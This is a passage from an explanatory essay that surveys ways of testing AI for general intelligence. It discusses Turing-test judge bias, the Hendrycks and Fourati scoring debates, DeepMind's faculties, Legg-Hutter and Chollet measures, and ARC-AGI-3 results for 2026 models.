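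The San Diego students identified the machines more often than the Prolific participants did. LLaMa-3.1 with the persona won 65% of its games against Prolific participants but only 45% against students. Shared culture is a plausible explanation, since the students could ask a witness about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. But they also did better with nearly every type of question, so they may just have been better interrogators. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which reports that a language model passed a Turing test in Finland, also found that results depended on the group. They depended partly on the signs of expertise that the human participants shared, and on how well those participants understood what AI can do.

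Slang and lunch spots are fairly harmless signs that someone belongs to a group, but political opinions can be signs too. *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse* (Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz, 2023) asked Americans whether tweets came from people or from bots (automated accounts). Both liberal and conservative tweets seemed more bot-like to members of the opposing party. On a scale from 1 (definitely human) to 7 (definitely a bot), Republicans rated liberal tweets 3.69 on average, and Democrats rated them 3.17. Democrats rated conservative tweets 4.39, and Republicans rated them 3.82.

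The researchers then repeated the exercise with tweets from real bots and real people, and the partisan bias was about the same size for both. *Not our kind of crowd!* (2025) found a similar pattern in an experiment with 619 participants, whose party leanings explained systematic mistakes in telling human profiles from bots.

Suppose the judges in a Turing test all teach at a trade-union college, and one of them asks both witnesses about a rail strike. The human witness, who runs a sandwich shop beside the station, is furious about it. The machine, trained on union pamphlets, says warmly that the drivers have no choice. If the judge thinks no person could be so hostile to the drivers, the machine wins the round. A panel of shopkeepers might have picked the sandwich shop owner as the human after reading the same answers.

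The bot studies didn't involve conversation, so the bias might shrink in a real Turing test, where a judge can ask follow-up questions. The bias was also smaller than the effect of whether a tweet actually came from a bot. In the study with real bots, Schweitzer and colleagues found that bot tweets scored about one point higher than human tweets, while the parties' ratings of the same tweets differed by about a third of a point. A bias of that size won't make ELIZA look human, but it could decide a contest between a good imitator and a person with unpopular opinions. Testers could check for it by recruiting judges with different politics and reporting win rates separately for each group.

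### A battery of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. It tests machines the way psychologists test children, with a separate test for each ability, rather than by whether they seem human. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the basis of most modern IQ tests.

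Psychologists built that theory using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has three layers: general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of digits, at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues turned the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10% each, and count a score of 100% as AGI. They weighted the domains equally to reward breadth.

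| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Updating a list held in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering a story after a delay | 0% | 0% |
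| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is wrong with a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reacting to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The paper gives GPT-5 a score of 57%, while a critique by Fares Fourati quotes 58%. Both figures are now out of date. The website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish the scores lists only these two models, so it can't be used to compare them with Astra or Fable 5.2.

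The battery leaves much less room for value conformity than the imitation game does. A model's score for repeating digits backwards, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's politics. Value conformity could most obviously affect the general knowledge score, where social science, history and culture are worth 2% each. The sample questions include requests to analyse the goals of the American civil rights movement and to describe the role of Iran's Guardian Council. An examiner in Tehran and one in Washington might mark the second answer differently. But even if every mark in those three areas depended on the examiner's outlook, the total would change by at most 6 points.

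Disagreement over values can also affect scores in subtler ways. One of the long-term memory tasks, "personalization adherence", tests whether a model remembers a user's rules and preferences and applies them later without a reminder. A model might remember that its user wants every answer to praise the governing party, but decline to do it. An examiner who checked only whether the model complied would record a memory failure. It would be better to ask the model what the preference was.

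The battery also has no fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the kinds of task and say that anyone can assess them by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the battery harder to prepare for and slower to go out of date, but two examiners could give the same model different totals because they chose different tasks.

### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

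GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories but still got more than half marks overall, because the total score is a simple average. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. People's abilities depend on each other, so someone who can't hold three facts in mind will struggle with a long argument, however well they reason about each fact. Fourati thinks general intelligence should require adequate ability in every essential domain.

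The choice of average affects how much a low score in one domain lowers the overall result. Suppose a test has two domains, each scored from 0 to 1. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by two. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root. The harmonic mean divides two by the sum of 1/score for each domain, so a low score lowers it even more than it lowers the geometric mean.

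| System | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Even | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The uneven system wins on the arithmetic mean and loses on the other two. All three means belong to one family, in which a number *p* controls how severely a low score counts:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

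Here s₁ to s_n are the domain scores. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at 0, but the result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. Fourati averages M_p over values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24% and GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%. On the geometric mean alone, GPT-5 gets 16%.

The 16% is above zero only because Fourati replaces any zero with one in a million. GPT-5 had a zero, which would otherwise have made the geometric mean zero. For the 57% version of GPT-5's scores, his method gives a geometric mean of 15% and an overall score of 23%. Replacing zeros with 1% would instead give a geometric mean of 39% and an overall score of about 36%. Few memory tests could distinguish an ability of 1% from one of a millionth, so a good part of the drop from 58% to 24% depends on a replacement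 value that nobody has measured.

The averaging method also affects how large an improvement appears. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. The arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, but the geometric mean would rise from 15% to 54%. A developer who reported the geometric mean could therefore announce a large gain after improving only memory storage.

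Fourati supports the lower figure by pointing out that 24% is closer than 58% to the scores of about 18% and 10% that two versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support because the percentages come from tests with different tasks and scales, and a harder set of puzzles would have supported an even lower figure.

The case of Henry Molaison also counts against treating every domain as essential. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of the brain of Molaison, a young American with severe epilepsy. Afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of new events, but when the psychologist Brenda Milner tested him two years later, his IQ was 112, which is above average. His poor memory would probably have greatly lowered his score on Fourati's measure. That lower score would have reflected a real limitation, because Molaison could never live independently again.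 Whether he was still generally intelligent depends on whether the term refers to how well someone thinks in the moment or how well they can manage over a month.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published its own framework for measuring progress towards AGI. It also has ten parts, called faculties, but it draws broadly on psychology and neuroscience rather than on one theory of IQ. Eight of them are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting an impulse). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these eight.

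The framework's protocol has three stages. Testers first give the AI system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, using questions kept private so that they can't have been in its training data. They then give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults. Finally, they work out where the system falls in the range of human results for each faculty. The resulting profile might show that a model reasons better than nearly everyone in the sample but learns worse than most.

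Human scores make a machine's score easier to interpret, because 70% on a memory task means little without knowing whether the typical adult gets 40% or 95%. Hendrycks and colleagues compare machines with a "well-educated adult" whom they describe but don't sample. DeepMind's second stage would test real people instead, at considerable expense.

Social cognition is the faculty for which a test can most easily end up measuring agreement with a group's values. DeepMind's description covers interpreting social information and responding appropriately in social situations. Interpreting social information is mostly a matter of fact. If Priya hides her brother's keys while he is out of the room, a model should predict that he will look where he left them, and people across cultures can agree on that answer. But to test whether a model responds appropriately, somebody has to decide what is appropriate.

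A test item might describe a junior accountant who notices a mistake on her director's slide during a client meeting. Of 1,000 people sampled, 600 might say they would tell him afterwards and 400 that they would speak up at once. If the testers treat the majority's answer as correct, a model that chooses to speak up loses the mark, and so do 400 adults who may understand the situation perfectly well. In a country where the proportions are reversed, the same model would gain the mark. The representative sample doesn't solve this problem, because it represents one population and shows only which norm is most popular there.

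The fight item in the children's intelligence test had the same flaw, and the same distinction helps. Testers can ask a model to predict how a named group would regard each response. A model that correctly predicts that the director would be humiliated and the client grateful has shown social understanding, whichever course it recommends. DeepMind could reasonably reply that prediction isn't enough, since a person who always knows what will offend and says it anyway does seem to lack a social skill. But that person might lack only the inclination to avoid offending people, and a test of capability needs to distinguish missing inclination from missing skill.

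### Tests based on human work

Some researchers think success at human jobs would be the best evidence of human-level intelligence. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", in which a machine would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines perform acceptably. Nilsson favoured a single system that people could teach to do thousands of jobs, rather than thousands of specialised systems.

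Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, recently gave the idea a more practical form. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) complains that companies announce AGI by setting a low standard for it, which misleads people as different as school pupils choosing a subject and chief executives choosing investments. He also thinks the original Turing test rewards the wrong things. In the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran the test for years, machines needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges.

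In Ng's "Turing-AGI Test", the candidate is either an AI or a skilled professional, and uses a computer with internet access and ordinary software, including video calls. A judge designs several days of work and keeps the plan secret beforehand. The candidate might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls while receiving feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

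The test keeps Turing's unpredictable judge but doesn't require the AI to deceive anyone. Several days of training and feedback would expose a weakness in learning that a five-minute chat would miss. But Ng doesn't say how many jobs a system must do or how many judges must agree. An AI that answered phones very well for a week would have shown that it can do one job, and it would need to do many more jobs to support a claim of generality.

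Somebody also has to decide what "as well as" means. Suppose the call centre sells extended warranties, and a caller asks whether a £30 kettle needs one. One operator recommends the warranty, and the other says truthfully that it would cost more than a new kettle. The company's supervisor might prefer the first operator, while the caller would prefer the second. If the supervisor does the marking, a machine can gain points by sharing the company's view that sales matter more than customers' interests.

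Under Nilsson's test, employers decide whether work is acceptable, as they usually do. An advantage is that they risk their own money on that judgment. But a ministry hiring a censor and a newspaper hiring a reporter want opposite things from a paragraph about the ministry, so an AI with the same abilities could be unemployable at one and highly valued at the other.

*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, compares AI systems' performance with that of skilled adults. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The framework assesses generality separately. The researchers classed ChatGPT as emerging AGI.

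Percentiles are objective for chess or typing, but for a eulogy or a school's discipline policy, someone must first rank the human attempts from worst to best, and the ranking will reflect what that person likes. The researchers sensibly recommend tasks that people value in real life, but leave the choice of tasks for later work. Until testers choose the tasks, "the 90th percentile" has no definite meaning for a system that is supposed to be general.

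Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet in December 2024 that Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten specific tasks by the end of 2027. Some of the tasks have a fairly clear standard, such as writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs, or turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, as Astra did with the Navier–Stokes proof. Others involve writing books that could win a Pulitzer Prize and screenplays that could win an Oscar. Prize juries have tastes, and sometimes politics, so a novel that flattered the jury's outlook could have an advantage over a better one. The two men agreed to let a panel of judges settle the bet, and the panel's tastes could also affect the result.

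Work-based tests are most trustworthy when success can be observed without relying on anyone's opinion. For example, whether a bridge stands does not depend on what the engineer's employer believes. Much professional work has no such check. In those cases, a tester could ask several judges with conflicting interests to mark the same work, then see whether the ranking stays the same from judge to judge.

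### The case that AGI is already here

In February 2026 *Nature* published a commentary by four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They argue that current language models already have general intelligence by any reasonable standard, including Turing's. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the three-party experiment.)

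Chen and colleagues start with what people demand of each other. Nobody is good at everything, and a surgeon who can't read music is still generally intelligent, so general intelligence can't require perfection or universal competence. It can't require superhuman ability either, since hardly any people have it. Chen and colleagues also reject the idea that an intelligence must resemble a human one, because a visitor from another planet could be intelligent while having a very different mind. They require only sufficient breadth and depth of ability.

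People infer their colleagues' intelligence from conversation, problems solved and help given, since they can't see it directly. Chen and colleagues think consistency requires the same inference for machines. Models have passed a Turing test, reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solved problems from doctoral exams and helped professional programmers. One of these successes might have a special explanation, such as memorised answers, but general intelligence is a simpler explanation for all of them than a separate one for each.

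In their commentary, Chen and colleagues answer most of the usual objections. Critics often say that the models invent facts, but people have false memories too. Critics also say that the models need far more training data than a child, but Chen and colleagues reply that how a system acquired an ability doesn't determine whether it has that ability. Lacking a body doesn't rule out intelligence either, since people wouldn't deny the intelligence of someone who communicated only by text.

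This is a good argument against raising the standard for general intelligence each time a machine meets it. It is also fairly resistant to the worry about value conformity, because the most impressive evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where agreeing with the examiner's politics doesn't improve the score. But those subjects show depth, and showing breadth also requires success at conversation, writing and advice, where the evidence relies much more on people's approval. A sceptic could accept all the mathematics and programming results and still question how much of the success in these other areas came from being agreeable.

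It is also unclear how much breadth is enough. Chen and colleagues require less than Hendrycks and colleagues do. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 was little more than halfway to AGI.

### Intelligence without a single scale

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), argue that the problem is the idea of a scale that runs from simple machines through human beings to superintelligence. They distinguish *familiar* intelligence, which has patterns of strength and weakness like those of people, from *strange* intelligence, which they expect AI to have. A strange intelligence might prove a hard theorem but also make a mistake that hardly any human would make. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and argue that any way of reducing that ability to one number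 is arbitrary.

GPT-5's total score depends on how the ten domains are weighted, even though its results in each domain stay the same. Equal weights give 57%. Leaving out memory storage and speed raises the total to 67.5%, and counting memory storage three times, because so much else depends on it, lowers it to 47.5%. A case can be made for each weighting.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that a silly mistake isn't enough to show that a system lacks general intelligence, which supports Chen and colleagues against critics who collect such mistakes. But a brilliant result doesn't show that a system is good at anything else, which weakens the commentary's inference from impressive examples. Psychologists can predict a good deal about a person's other abilities from a high IQ score because they have studied how abilities correlate in people, but those correlations may not hold for a machine. The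 overlap that Desai and colleagues found between capability benchmarks is at most a hint that they do.

Some models can still be ranked without a single scale. A model that does better than another in all ten domains is ahead on any weighting. GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 in every domain, so it is ahead unless all the weight falls on the three domains where they tied. When each model leads in some domains, the ranking depends on how much each ability matters, and whoever sets the weights is expressing a preference about what minds are for. A military academy and a hospice, for example, could sincerely choose different weights and so rank the models differently.

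## Tests based on success across many goals and on learning new tasks

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as success at many goals in many environments. Nearly twenty years earlier, Legg and Hutter had turned a very similar definition into a formula that needs no human judges or comparison group. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, later objected that success can come from practice, and proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns. Both ideas lead to tests made of abstract tasks, where a system can't easily gain points by sharing the examiner's politics.

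### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter describe an *agent*, which can be a person, an animal or a program, exchanging signals with an *environment*, such as a game or a puzzle. In each round, the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward, then chooses an action. Nobody explains the rules, so the agent has to learn from the rewards it receives which actions lead to higher rewards.

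One of their examples is a coin game. In each round the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are heavily biased towards heads, an intelligent player will notice and start guessing two.

Legg and Hutter's measure is a weighted sum of the agent's expected rewards:

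Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, as a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions |
| μ | An environment, as a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward |
| E | All environments that a computer can simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1 |
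| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | The complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen computer, the *reference machine* |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test should answer 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to success in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure, because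 the environments people care about need not have short descriptions.

A toy case with three environments shows how the sum works. In the button game, the agent earns a reward by pressing left. In the alternation game, it earns one by doing the opposite of what it did last time. The third environment is chess. If the shortest programs for these games are 2, 3 and 6 bits long (real ones would be far longer), the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64.

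| Agent | Button game | Alternation game | Chess | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.188 |
| Chess computer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.203 |
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.327 |

The learner's score is 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/64, or about 0.327. The chess computer acts at random in the other two games, and its perfect chess adds only 1/64 to its score. Legg and Hutter rank a random agent, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and a simple learning program in the same order.

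### Success at any goal

The formula contains no list of good goals, because the goal in each environment is whatever that environment rewards. Suppose one environment rewards praising the governor, and another, whose program is equally long, rewards insulting him. An agent that always praises him gets 1 in the first and 0 in the second. An agent that always insults him gets the reverse, so the two do equally well overall. An agent that tries both and then repeats whichever is rewarded might get 0.9 in each, so it does much better than either.

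The weight on agreement with a particular group, *b* in the earlier equation for a test score, is zero for this measure. But the measure still mixes capability with propensity, because Legg and Hutter assumed that the agent wants the reward. They did so deliberately, reasoning that nobody could observe the intelligence of an agent that pursued nothing. An agent that understood the insult game perfectly but declined to insult anyone would score the same as one that never worked out the rules.

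### The choice of reference machine

The weights depend on the reference machine, because a program's length depends on the computer that runs it. Chess takes one short command on a machine with chess built in, and a much longer program on a machine without it. *Universal Intelligence* points out that switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, the length of a translator between the two, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. But K is an exponent in the formula, so even a 10-bit difference can multiply an environment's weight by 1,024.

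In the toy case, a machine with chess built in might need 1 bit for chess, 4 for the button game and 5 for the alternation game. The weights become 1/2, 1/16 and 1/32. The chess computer now scores 0.547, the learner 0.131 and the random agent 0.047, although every agent plays every game as well as before.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this can happen in the most extreme way. For any fixed way of acting that a computer can follow, including doing nothing at all, there is a reference machine that puts its score as close to the maximum as anyone likes. Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, gets the top score when the tester and the agent use the same machine, but can get almost nothing if the tester chooses another. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which Hutter had co-authored, is "entirely subjective".

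Leike and Hutter's *dogmatic prior* is close to the problem of value conformity. They start with any set of rules for behaviour, which they compare to an ideology, and add an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rules but permanently stops giving reward after the first disobedience. They then choose a machine that gives this environment, say, 100 times the weight of everything else combined. An agent that plans with those weights expects disobedience to earn at most about 1% of the possible reward, so it obeys unless it expects even less from obeying. An obedient agent never discovers whether the punishment is real, because it sees the same things either way. A tester who scored agents using this machine would rate obedience to the rules as nearly perfect intelligence.

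The translator can be short. In this example, any program for the ordinary machine would run on the rigged one with about 7 extra bits. Translating in the other direction takes more bits, because the translator has to contain the rules.

Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, and no honest tester would choose one by accident. But nobody has found a natural machine that would settle which one a test should use. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive one from how easily machines simulate each other, and found that this method doesn't produce one. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine doesn't help much, because someone has to choose the standard.

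A well-meant choice of background information could also favour one outlook. Legg and Hutter suggest that testers who want to include knowledge of the world could measure complexity relative to background information such as Wikipedia. If a ministry used its own encyclopaedia instead, environments that matched it would have shorter descriptions and so more weight. Testers can reduce the problem by publishing the machine and the background information, then checking whether the ranking stays the same when either is changed.

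They also need a substitute for K, which no program can calculate exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" version that generates interactive environments automatically and allows for agents that think at different speeds. The AGI Society's comparison of AGI tests includes this version.

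### Efficiency at learning new skills

A developer could train a system on millions of examples of every task in a test. It would then do well even if it could hardly learn anything new. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet therefore treats skill as something that intelligence produces, and defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His measure takes account of *priors*, which are what a system knows before it starts, *experience*, which is the practice it gets, and *generalisation difficulty*, which is how far the task goes beyond that practice. In simplified form:

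intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems learn a card game that is equally unfamiliar to both, and they reach the same standard. Both start with knowledge worth 10 practice games, but one then needs 20 games and the other 20,000. Adding prior knowledge to practice gives denominators of 30 and 20,010, so the quick learner scores 667 times as high as the slow one. Chollet applies the same principle but measures these quantities in information rather than games.

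The measure controls for memorised answers in two ways. Extra practice increases the denominator, and a question whose answer was in the training data has a generalisation difficulty of roughly zero. A child who recites the catechism perfectly, or a model that has memorised a party's programme, would therefore score almost nothing for it. Either could score something by applying the doctrine to a case that nobody had covered.

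Chollet's measure is less universal than Legg and Hutter's. He thinks intelligence only makes sense relative to a range of tasks, and that general AI should be compared with people on tasks that require roughly the knowledge people start with. Somebody has to choose those tasks and decide what counts as starting knowledge. These choices play a similar role to the choice of reference machine in Legg and Hutter's measure, but outsiders can argue about them more easily because they can look at the tasks.

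A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. A retired doctor may take weeks to learn a new phone but still recognise a rare disease from across a waiting room. On Chollet's measure, her diagnosis is the result of past learning and is little evidence of her intelligence now, though many patients would see it as strong evidence.

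The measure is also hard to apply to a commercial model because outsiders don't know everything in its training data, so they can't calculate the denominator. The practical alternative is to invent tasks that are unlikely to be in that data.

### How an ARC-AGI-3 game works

Chollet's paper introduced a set of such tasks, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, came to believe that developers had trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not they meant to target the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3, given a puzzle as plain numbers, correctly translated them into ARC's colours, although nobody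 had told it that the puzzle came from ARC or which number meant which colour.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. A model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. In the game tu93, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. It must work out which patch of colour it controls, how the other patches behave and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the rules it discovered in earlier ones.

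The designers banned letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and cultural conventions such as green for "go". The games rely only on what the foundation calls core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, shapes can be inside one another, and some things move with a purpose. The games are the same for every model, whatever its political views.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

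The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a typical person among those who completed the level on their first attempt:

level score = (human actions ÷ model actions)²

A model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 40 gets about 6%. Squaring the ratio penalizes trial and error. Models can earn a small bonus for beating the human figure, but not enough to make up for levels they fail to finish. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a model that matches the human figure on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. If it needed twice the human figure on the third level, it would score only 25%.

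Only actions in the game count toward the score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model can think for as long as it likes between moves without losing marks. The score therefore measures how much experience the model needed, but not how much time or money it took to run.

### Scores from March to December 2026

When the foundation launched the test, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another. The difference between those two scores came from the *harness*, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. A provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compresses older parts of a long session so that the model can still use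 them.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's results table lists the later adapter scores, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard scores. Either model could truthfully be called the winner, because Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with an adapter.

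Astra's two headline scores also came from runs with different amounts of reasoning effort. At the maximum setting, it scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. The adapter, which kept Astra's train of thought, evidently helped far more than extra reasoning effort. Across all six settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness but never fell below 96.7% with the adapter.

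OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was surprised GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at these games, since the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks. The official score was 7.8%, but OpenAI reported 38.3% when it kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised older material. Chollet partly agreed in a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejected harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but accepted general settings available to every customer.

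That distinction seems right. The 99.9% score is the better measure of what Astra can do in the form available to customers, since we wouldn't judge an accountant's ability by erasing her memory after every ledger entry. The standard score measures only how well the model does when it has to rely on its own notes. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions too, and now publishes both scores.

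With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it solved a game. But Astra's standard run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 per game, while a human participant's fee was about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

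### What high ARC-AGI-3 scores show

Developers may have trained their models on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the test's format became public. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, nearly four times the previous record. But it improved on its predecessor much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by the researcher Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre, although his test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

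Astra also came after the format was public, so the same question applies to its score. The foundation had tried to limit the benefit of such training by keeping 110 of the games private and designing them to differ from the 25 it published. Memorised solutions therefore can't explain Astra's result, but practice at exploring grid games might explain part of it. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 competition for purpose-built systems with 72.56%, so a system can score well on games of this kind without any claim to general intelligence.

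The scores may partly reflect an ability the designers didn't intend to measure. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that success depends on perception more than planning, since the model has to turn a grid of numbers into something like a picture. The foundation disagrees. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1% with a harness built by researchers at Duke University, so it could evidently handle the grid once it had a suitable strategy. However, a purpose-built harness can also make a grid easier to interpret, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

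OpenAI announced in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. That is a fair description of the adapter score. But ARC Prize had warned from the start that saturation would not prove AGI, and repeated this when it published Astra's results. The games have fixed rules, a small world and a definite way to win, none of which is true of most of life. ARC Prize still calls Astra's result a major advance towards generalisation. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as discovering existing rules.

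### Discovery as a test of general intelligence

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of this kind, often called the Einstein test. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

A model that only repeated approved answers would fail, because the textbooks of 1911 taught Newton's theory. To pass, the model would have to depart from the accepted view, and examiners could judge its answer without relying on anyone's approval. They could check its equations against a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already measured, which general relativity explains and Newton's theory couldn't.

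The test would be hard to run fairly. A single modern footnote in a reprinted book could reveal the answer. There is also far less text from before 1911 than developers use today, so the model might fail only because it had too little to learn from. On the other hand, the model would have Einstein's own early papers, including his 1907 insight that a falling person doesn't feel their own weight. The examiners, who know the answer, might also keep asking leading questions until the model found it.

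Success would be very strong evidence of creativity in physics, but it wouldn't show that the model could comfort a grieving child or run a shop. Failure would show even less, since nearly all of Einstein's colleagues at the university in Prague, who were generally intelligent, would have failed too.

Sam Altman proposed a test based on an unsolved problem when he spoke with David Deutsch, a physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, in Berlin in September 2025. Deutsch thinks that a real AGI must be able to disobey, and he doubted that systems like ChatGPT were on the way to general intelligence. Altman asked whether he would change his mind if a future GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics, and could explain which problems it had been thinking about and why it chose them. Deutsch said he would, and Altman accepted this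 as the test.

No developer could leak the answer into the training data, because nobody knows it. Requiring an explanation is meant to rule out a lucky guess or a blind search through millions of equations. But a language model can write a convincing explanation even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, so examiners would also need records of what it tried along the way.

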